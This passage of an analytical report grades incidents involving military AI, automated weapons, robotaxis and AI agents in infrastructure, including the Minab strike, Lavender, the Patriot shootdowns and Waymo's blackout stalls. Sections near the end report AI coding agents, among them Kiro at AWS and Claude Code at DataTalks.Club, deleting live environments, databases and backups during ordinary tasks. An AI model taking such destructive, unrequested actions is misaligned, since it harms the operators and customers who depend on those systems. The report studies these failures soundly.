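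It is much harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. The building had been in the database for years, and a slower, manual process might have hit it too. But without Maven, staff would have struggled to prepare so many targets in a few days, and they could not have relied on software to find old records. A shorter list might have left the school out, or given someone time to look at a recent photograph. A strict reader could therefore choose "unknown". "Contributing" seems slightly better because people who worked on the inquiry reportedly named overreliance on AI as one of the causes, and they had evidence that outsiders lack.

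The grade should change to "present without effect" if Maven's logs show that the school went from the old list to the commander without anyone relying on the software to check it. It should change to "main cause" if the logs show that Maven picked out the building on its own, or raised it from low to high priority for bad reasons, and that reviewers simply accepted this. No public evidence supports the second possibility. The UN mission's finding of recklessness, if correct, also counts against it, because that finding emphasises what people knew and chose to do.

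The grade applies to Maven as a whole and not to Claude. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that Claude powers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also found that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role. Early stories that "Claude bombed a school" were wrong, or at least claimed far more than the evidence supported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* more cautiously describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" system that was "reportedly implicated".

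### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm. The behaviour that Bloomberg's sources described at Central Command would be an omission error, since the staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the records were sound.

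Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flying task had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain readings. Some had an automated aid that alerted them when a response was due. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but imperfect and that the gauges were always right. On the few occasions when the aid failed to give an alert, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The gauges showed both groups the same information, but the students with the aid had mostly stopped reading them closely.

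Unlike students at a simulator, targeting officers have training and know that lives depend on their work. Their expertise may not protect them much, though, since some of the same researchers had already found similar errors among professional pilots. The staff preparing the Iran strikes also had a harder job than the students in one respect. The students could have found the right answer by looking at a gauge in front of them, but a reviewer at Central Command would have had to suspect the database and check another source.

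### What a weaker review costs

This matters more as the number of targets grows. Nobody has published the real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose planners prepare 1,000 targets, and 1% of the records are stale because they still list a site as military after it has become civilian. The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of targets, times the share of stale records, times the share of those that the review misses.

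There are ten bad records. A review that catches 90% of them leaves one wrong strike:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1

If people hurry, or assume that the software has already checked, and the review catches only 50%, five wrong strikes remain:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 5

Neither the database nor the targeting software got any worse between the two cases. A slower campaign of 100 targets with the careful review would produce an average of 0.1 wrong strikes, or about one in every ten such campaigns. Going from that to 1,000 targets with the weak review multiplies the expected number of wrong strikes by fifty. The larger number of targets accounts for a factor of ten, and the weaker review accounts for a factor of five.

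Adding reviewers helps less if they all consult the same database entry, because their checks are then not independent. If five people checked each target independently and each caught half of the bad records, the ten wrong strikes would fall to about 0.3. In the extreme case, where the other four reviewers approve whatever the first one approved, five would remain. Something close to this seems to have happened at Minab. Investigators reportedly found high confidence in the military classification at every stage, and the obvious explanation is that each stage took the classification from the stage before.

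In the same example, AI could reduce the number of wrong strikes. Software that compared every entry with current maps and recent photographs would be a partly independent check, and some targeting experts want a tool that flags conflicts with public services such as Google Maps. If the software caught eight of the ten stale records and human reviewers still caught 90% of the remaining two, the expected number of wrong strikes would fall to 0.2. If the reviewers became less careful because the software was so good, and caught only half of those two, the expected number would be one, the same as with careful reviewers and no software. The source who described Palantir's new function said that it had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. Whether it makes strikes safer overall depends on how carefully human reviewers check targets once they have it.

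Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that gave the software its name. He has warned that people may come to depend on machine outputs and cut critical review short. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. More staff with better training would probably have raised the odds of catching the Minab entry at a lower cost than any new model, although the military could invest in both.

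### Lavender in Gaza

The closest earlier case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to estimate how likely each person was to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. A sample check had indicated that roughly 10% of its identifications were wrong, and the army accepted this error rate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

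On those figures, about 3,700 of the people on the list would not have been militants. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. At 20 seconds per name, one reviewer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. A reviewer who checks only a person's sex would not find any of the men the system had wrongly marked.

The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The officers and the army disagree about both what the system does and how carefully people used it. The accounts of six sources from inside the operation are substantial evidence, but the sources are anonymous, and no public inquiry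 has examined the system's records for a particular strike.

The bombing of Gaza caused many times the harm required for level 4. Lavender's role in these deaths is unknown, because the army's description implies that AI played little part in them, while the officers' description implies that it was at least a contributing cause. If the officers are right, Lavender's errors also had a different cause from the one at Minab. The error about the school came from outdated information about a place, which a correct entry would have fixed. Lavender's errors were wrong inferences about people, which can happen even when an army keeps every record up to date.

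## Autonomous weapons and military vehicles

Maven and Lavender produce recommendations and people decide what to do with them, whereas an autonomous weapon can act by itself. A radar or camera collects signals, software classifies their source, and the machine fires or steers. The sensors then take a new reading and the cycle repeats. A drone boat, for example, might classify an object ahead as a vessel and turn to port.

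A weapon may need a human to approve each shot, or it may fire unless a human vetoes the shot in time. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing. For example, a crew might have 60 seconds to respond to a radar contact but need 90 to check it properly. If they do nothing in that time, a weapon that needs approval won't fire, and a real missile may hit them, whereas a weapon that allows only a veto will fire and may kill a friendly pilot. Armies that expect fast missiles therefore have a legitimate reason to settle for a veto. In practice, the difference matters less if operators approve nearly everything the software proposes.

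### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which established this sequence:

1. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet.
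2. The battery's computer compared the jet's flight path with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The path matched.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with a code. No reply came.
4. The screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.
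5. The crew had about one minute to decide. Its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it did. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the known threat from Iraq |
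| Rules of engagement | They did not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had classed as a missile |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms |
| "Autonomous" operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other traffic |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery lacked the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used |
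| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

In this list, "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a full link to its headquarters, not that the weapon fired without its crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation was probably enough on its own to cause the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The crew's haste also mattered, because if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

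The American investigators placed more of the blame on the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they faulted the jet's IFF and found that the crew that shot it down had followed existing rules without negligence. The British account seems more reliable because it lists a fault in Britain's own aircraft as well as the American faults.

Two more incidents followed. On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's equipment but hurt nobody. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars close to one another could produce a false ballistic-missile track when they followed the same aircraft. A human had to approve the computer's recommendation, but a later review by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings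 quotes, found that the operator had done so "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

Patriot did well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. When sorties outnumber missiles by that much, even an accurate classifier gives many false alarms. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 41 false alarms, and more than four in five warnings would be wrong. The crews' training to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack, in which most warnings would be right.

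The Board wanted operators to have more control. Brookings reports that the Army now requires manual mode against aircraft and cruise missiles, so that a person decides when to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews can use either mode but typically choose automatic. This rule would not obviously have saved the Tornado, which the computer had classed as an anti-radiation missile.

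Both shootdowns are level 4, and the loss of the battery's equipment is level 2. AI's role is rated "absent" in all three, because Patriot followed criteria that people had written. The AI Incident Database nevertheless includes the F/A-18 shootdown as *Incident 445*, with a machine-generated label that lists AI as the main cause. If the scale measured the role of automation instead of AI, both shootdowns would be rated "contributing".

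### The Vincennes, and what carries over to learned models

In the best-known earlier case, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them.

Ding discusses two possible reasons. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not its rate of climb, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have been told about the wrong plane. The event is level 4 and again involved no AI.

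Neither Patriot nor Aegis used a learned model to identify these aircraft. But a crew with one minute to decide, trained to trust its screen and surrounded by friendly traffic, would face much the same problem with a learned model, and automation bias would affect the crew either way.

The errors themselves are a weaker guide to learned systems. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. With a learned classifier, engineers would have to retrain the model and then test whether the fault had gone. Its mistakes may also depend on glare, dust or an unfamiliar paint scheme. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Brookings, warns that battlefields always vary more than the data engineers use to build and test these systems. But a trained model might have picked up differences between a Tornado and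 a missile that nobody had thought to write down. The events of 1988 and 2003 don't show whether learned models would make more mistakes or fewer.

### Complexity or bad acquisition?

Normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and a small fault spreads before anyone can step in. Patriot seems to fit this description because it had many interacting parts and left its crew a minute to think.

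Ding argues that this explanation starts too late, because the important mistakes usually happen years earlier, when officials and contractors specify the software. The US military has typically used a "waterfall" process, in which requirements, design, coding and testing happen in sequence. Operators try the system near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. This leads to confusing displays, weaknesses that developers miss because they don't know how crews will use the system, and known faults that nobody fixes.

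His clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software's timing had drifted because the computer had been running for so long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they had not prioritised it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long. Better contact between developers and crews might well have prevented the deaths. The event is level 4, and AI played no role in it.

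The other cases give the argument mixed support. Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or taught crews about it. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that IFF failures seen in many exercises had never led to a robust fix. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for Aegis to display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Ding concedes that the false track in the F/A-18 case fits Perrow's account better, because it came from an interaction between radars that would have been hard to discover in development.

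Hindsight is a problem for Ding's argument, since investigators can usually find an ignored warning after a disaster. He has a partial answer, because congressional auditors finished their interviews about Aegis months before the Vincennes shootdown, and their report criticised tests in which crews could guess the direction and timing of the mock attacks. Selection bias is a bigger problem. If the military bought most of its software through the waterfall process, it also used that process to buy many systems that never killed anyone, so the process alone can't explain why the ones Ding studied failed.

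Ding's one positive case is scheduling software that the US Air Force used in the Kabul airlift of 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and made a series of fixes within 12 hours when the software had trouble handling the number of flights. This is encouraging, but it was a single operation, and the software assigned landing slots and did not control weapons.

On balance, the acquisition argument explains the Tornado and Dhahran cases better than normal-accident theory does, but not the F/A-18 case. The two explanations are compatible, because a poor acquisition process can produce an overcomplicated system, but they suggest different remedies. Ding would involve operators from the start and revise the software often, though frequent revision may work less well for learned models, since retraining can fix one error and introduce another. Perrow's theory implies that some fast, complex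 jobs are too dangerous to automate if a mistake would be intolerable.

### The US tests of 2025

Many companies that build military drones say they already follow Ding's recommendation to give users unfinished machines early and fix what breaks. Their drones had many failures in 2025.

Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) adds that the second boat struck a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined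 medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The contractor, which was later involved in the November 2026 ground stop, defended its product.

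Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the control software Lattice, had several failures. In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped. Crews towed boats to shore until 9 a.m. the next day, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration. The Navy said the exercise had been safe.

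In the table, an event is level 1 if it damaged only the machines being tested and level 2 if it damaged anything else.

| Event in 2025 | Reported cause | Severity | AI role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: Anduril's Ghost X helicopter drone spins and crashes in Germany | A rotor problem | 1 | Present without effect |
| May: drone boats running Lattice stop at sea | The boats rejected their inputs | 1 | Unknown |
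| Early summer: a drone boat capsizes a support boat | Software failures and human error | 2 | Unknown |
| July: two drone boats collide | Software failures and human error | 1 | Unknown |
| August: a test of Anduril's Anvil anti-drone system starts a 22-acre fire | None established publicly | 2 | Unknown |
| November: two of Anduril's Altius drones crash in Air Force tests | None established publicly | 1 | Unknown |

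Many grades are "unknown" because the public accounts rarely identify the component that failed. Autonomy software usually combines learned models, which might recognise a boat in a camera image, with ordinary code that passes commands around. When a boat rejects its inputs, the fault seems to be in the ordinary code. The collision could have happened because a learned model failed to recognise an obstacle, but a lost message or a bad wave would also explain it.

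Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that the crashes were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* also gives the company's figure of more than 2,000 flying hours for Altius. In a blog post quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and called failure an essential part of development. It said that it had found and fixed the fault that led to the boats being towed before testing resumed. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*, chief executive Brian Schimpf blamed the bad press on an industry that resents disruption.

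The company has a point about testing, because a firm that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and deaths in the field are a much worse way to discover faults. But it has not published how many flights failed, and Reuters could not find out. Six crashes would be reassuring alongside hundreds of successful tests, but not in a total of twenty. The sailors' warning is more worrying than the crashes, because early feedback from users like them is supposed to make this method safe, and they said the company had misguided them.

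### Ukraine, Libya and the search for confirmed deaths

Anduril's machines also struggled in combat. Reuters reports that the company sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, where Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted their flight plans. The company said that jamming had cut the hit rates of many drones there to 10 to 15%, and that the redesigned Ghost X later met new standards. *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025) states that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, says that Altius has destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This case is level 2 because drones were lost. AI's role is unknown. Jamming disrupts a drone's navigation or its radio link, so these figures are weak evidence about whether software can recognise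 a target.

Jamming is a large part of why both sides want automatic target recognition. Commonly, a human pilot picks a vehicle on the video feed, and a learned model keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch after the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. This suggests that software can follow a target a person has chosen, but it doesn't measure how often software choosing its own targets would pick an ambulance instead of an army truck. Measuring that would require records of what each drone saw and what it hit, which armies at war have good reasons to keep secret.

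The most famous claim that a machine chose its own target comes from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting there in 2020, when government forces pursued retreating troops. The panel wrote that either drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted the troops down, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers reported this as perhaps the first time a robot had decided to kill someone.

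The panel's wording establishes what the weapon could do but not which mode anyone used, and it does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised autonomous attack and machine learning, but its chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so. The event would be level 4 if a Kargu-2 killed anyone, but no such death has been proven, and AI's role is unknown.

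There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in 2025 or 2026 of an autonomous weapon that uses machine learning killing someone by choosing the wrong target. The American tests caused no reported deaths. Drones guided by machine learning have very probably killed soldiers in Ukraine, but a drone that kills the person its operator aimed at has worked as intended. Evidence of a failure would have to show that the model switched to someone else or chose the victim without a human. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the explosion usually destroys the drone's records and the side that launched it has little reason to publish any others.

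## AI used to run power, water, transport and cloud services

As with weapons, some civilian software only advises people and some acts by itself. Most AI in power and water companies appears to be advisory. For example, an engineer can ignore a program's prediction of tomorrow's electricity demand. But driverless taxis steer themselves, and some companies now let AI agents change live computer systems. Most of the documented failures involve these taxis or agents.

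### What AI does in these services

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that energy and water operators use AI for demand forecasting, monitoring, operational decisions and predictive maintenance (estimating from sensor readings when a part will fail). Some uses are modest. T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time* reports that the utility Ameren Missouri searched the records of 10,000 customer meters and found 73 with significant unmanaged charging of electric cars.

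A more ambitious system runs at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Power companies ask CAISO for permission before they take a generator or a line out of service for repair. CAISO receives about 700 new requests a day, and reviewing a day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of analysts' time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that a set of AI agents now analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and decide.

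Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, and he gives no error rate. That is a serious gap. Repairing two lines at once can overload a third, even when either repair alone would be harmless, so how often the agents miss such conflicts matters more than how fast they work.

Several industry sources agree that direct AI control is rare. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that utilities are adopting AI quickly for forecasting and planning, but still make limited use of it for real-time autonomous control, for security, regulatory and operational reasons. A practitioner's snapshot in Energy Central's *The Digital Rust* rates utilities' use of AI agents as "minimal". S&P Global describes a 2026 survey of utilities and oil and gas companies in which 54% of general-purpose applications had received some AI investment, but this doesn't show whether the AI controls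 anything.

None of these sources counts the systems in use. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* warns that its comparison of AI energy tools relies on vendors' claims that the laboratory has not tested. The description of AI's use as "mostly advice" is therefore a judgement by people who follow the industry, not a measured share.

### How a fault would reach customers

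Suppose a model forecasts that a region will need 100,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity tomorrow evening, and the true figure turns out to be 104,000. The error would spread in four steps:

1. The grid operator schedules enough power plants to meet the forecast, plus a reserve.
2. In the evening, demand exceeds what those plants produce. The frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles a second in North America, starts to fall.
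3. Automatic controls raise output within seconds, and operators call on the reserve and on neighbouring grids.
4. If this isn't enough, relays disconnect whole districts so that the rest of the grid survives. Engineers call this load shedding.

Customers lose power only at the last step. Operators also have hours to notice the mistake, because they compare the forecast with actual demand throughout the day.

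A wrong command is more dangerous because it can skip the first three steps. *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), from the consultancy Gartner, gives a hypothetical example in which a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off entire regions.

The usual protections stop only some of these faults. Protective relays respond to measured current and voltage, so a bad forecast doesn't affect them. But they are designed to protect equipment, and would not normally block a mistaken command to disconnect a healthy line. To recover, staff must override the controller and reconnect the line by hand. RAND Europe lists "workforce deskilling" among its concerns, and staff who rarely run a system manually may well be slow when they have to. For software, the main protection is rollback to the last version that worked, which fails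 if the bad change also destroyed the backup.

When an AI system only gives advice, people have one more chance to stop a fault. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a survey of new entries in the AI Incident Database, mentions a hospital alert, purportedly generated by AI, that warned of sepsis in a dialysis patient. The alert prompted staff to consider intravenous fluids that could have been inappropriate for that patient, but a clinician intervened.

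### The Amazon interruption

In early 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI coding tool had helped cause an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

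Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The only service that failed was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and it failed in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to Gizmodo, the company also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

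The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon does not deny in its published reply that Kiro made the change. The wrong permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did so. An ordinary script would have deleted it only if somebody had written that instruction, and an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated. But with correct permissions, Kiro's choice would have been harmless.

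AI's role is best graded "contributing", because the human error mattered at least as much. The event barely reaches level 3, because customers lost a tool for viewing bills but their own systems kept running. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests a second person might have stopped the change.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident at AWS. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", while according to Gizmodo's summary, the incident did not affect any customer-facing service. Perhaps an internal system failed, and Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether that counts as affecting AWS.

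Older automation has done more damage at AWS than AI tools have. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions another, far more disruptive outage that the company blamed on a bug in its automation software.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had four serious failures in one week. During one six-hour failure, customers could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector about an outage that month, and that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

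*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal Amazon document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting about them. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* quotes another line from the document, which attributed the incidents to new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

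Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's mistake spread too far. But if the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, AI contributed to the failure, even if better safeguards would have contained it.

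The wiki incident was a case of overreliance, and like the Minab strike, it began with a record that nobody had updated. If customers lost service, it is a level 3 incident, with AI as a contributing cause. AI's role in the six-hour failure is unknown because Amazon has not said which of the four incidents involved the tool. An online shop is not usually considered critical infrastructure, but many companies that run essential services write and deploy software in the same way.

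### Agents that deleted live systems

Atherton's survey covers 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. Seven concern agents or similar tools, including Kiro, that failed while doing ordinary work, and none of the seven involves a power or water company. Another seven concern machines and navigation in the physical world. The table grades the most relevant cases, apart from Kiro. It grades destroyed data like damaged equipment, on the assumption that a company can't serve its customers normally if its live database disappears.

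| Case | Reported result | Severity | AI role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a coding agent, at DataTalks.Club | Deleted the live infrastructure, the database and its snapshots | 3 | Unknown, but at least contributing |
| A Cursor coding agent at PocketOS | Deleted the live database while working on a task in a test environment | 3 | Unknown, but at least contributing |
| Google's Antigravity coding tool | Deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a cache | 2 | Unknown, but at least contributing |
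| Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China | Stopped in traffic during a system failure and stranded passengers | 3 | Unknown |
| A double-decker bus in Spokane, Washington | Followed its navigation system to a low bridge; seven people were hurt | 2 | Unknown, possibly absent |

The DataTalks.Club agent deleted snapshots, which are saved copies of a system and were one way to undo its mistake. Companies can guard against this by keeping a copy that the agent has no permission to delete. The navigation system in the Spokane case may have used a conventional route search with no learned model, and the database's description does not call the system AI.

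These records are useful as examples but can't provide a failure rate. They come from public reports, which are more likely to cover dramatic deletions, and nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed safely.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

The clearest case of direct AI control going wrong in a city began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operated about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

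Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout. But the blackout also caused a surge in these requests, and cars waited for answers in the road, some of them in the middle of intersections.

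Waymo later told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That could be plenty on a normal day but far too few in a blackout, as a hypothetical example shows. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 operators could answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each sent a request every five minutes, 200 would arrive each minute and the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take more than four minutes to be answered.

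*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is hard to reconcile with a fleet of about 1,000. Presumably some cars stopped more than once.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that crews had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that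 a state law would soon require companies to connect such callers to a human within 30 seconds.

Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That fits the city's count of at least three, but the count is a poor measure of the danger when one obstruction holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

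Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, called the event a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. The staffing figures support him, but the software also determined what a car did while it waited. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the stoppages in traffic lanes show why engineering standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. A car that had pulled over to the kerb would have needed help just as much but would have been less likely to block an ambulance.

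The stoppage was level 3. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, and none of the accounts links a death to the delays. AI was a contributing cause, alongside the blackout and the shortage of remote staff.

Waymo has since changed its software so that the company can send information about a regional outage to the whole fleet, and cars can cross dark intersections without a remote worker's confirmation. This removes both the queue for confirmation and a human check. The change is probably an improvement, but the 7,000 crossings are imperfect evidence of that, because remote workers had confirmed an unknown number of them.

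### Data centres as customers of the grid

AI also strains power grids by using electricity. The data centres that train and run AI models draw enormous amounts of power and can stop drawing it in a fraction of a second. AI controls no part of the grid when this happens, and the equipment that disconnects a data centre follows settings that engineers chose. The data centre may host ordinary websites as well as AI.

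When the grid's voltage dips, a data centre switches to batteries and, if necessary, generators. This protects its computers, but power plants are then producing more electricity than customers are using. The grid's frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise too far, they can damage equipment or cause more disconnections.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how a grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand on 10 July 2024. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's main grids. A part failed on a transmission line, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to bring the line back, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres count such dips. After three in a minute, they typically move to backup power and stay there until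 someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of the demand left the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours.

A much larger event followed two years later, at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure put a line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on the regional grid, operated by PJM, fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, or about 3.8%. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when NERC's standards allow 30. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives a lower figure for the disconnected load, roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to that of the first group alone.

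The grid therefore absorbed a sudden imbalance about as large as the forecast error in the earlier example. This is only partly reassuring, because operators can turn plants down more easily than they can replace 4,000 MW of missing supply.

Nobody reported lost service or damaged equipment, so the event does not reach any of the five severity levels, and AI played no role in it. It was still a near miss, and events of this kind are getting bigger. The American Public Power Association cites NERC's count of two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

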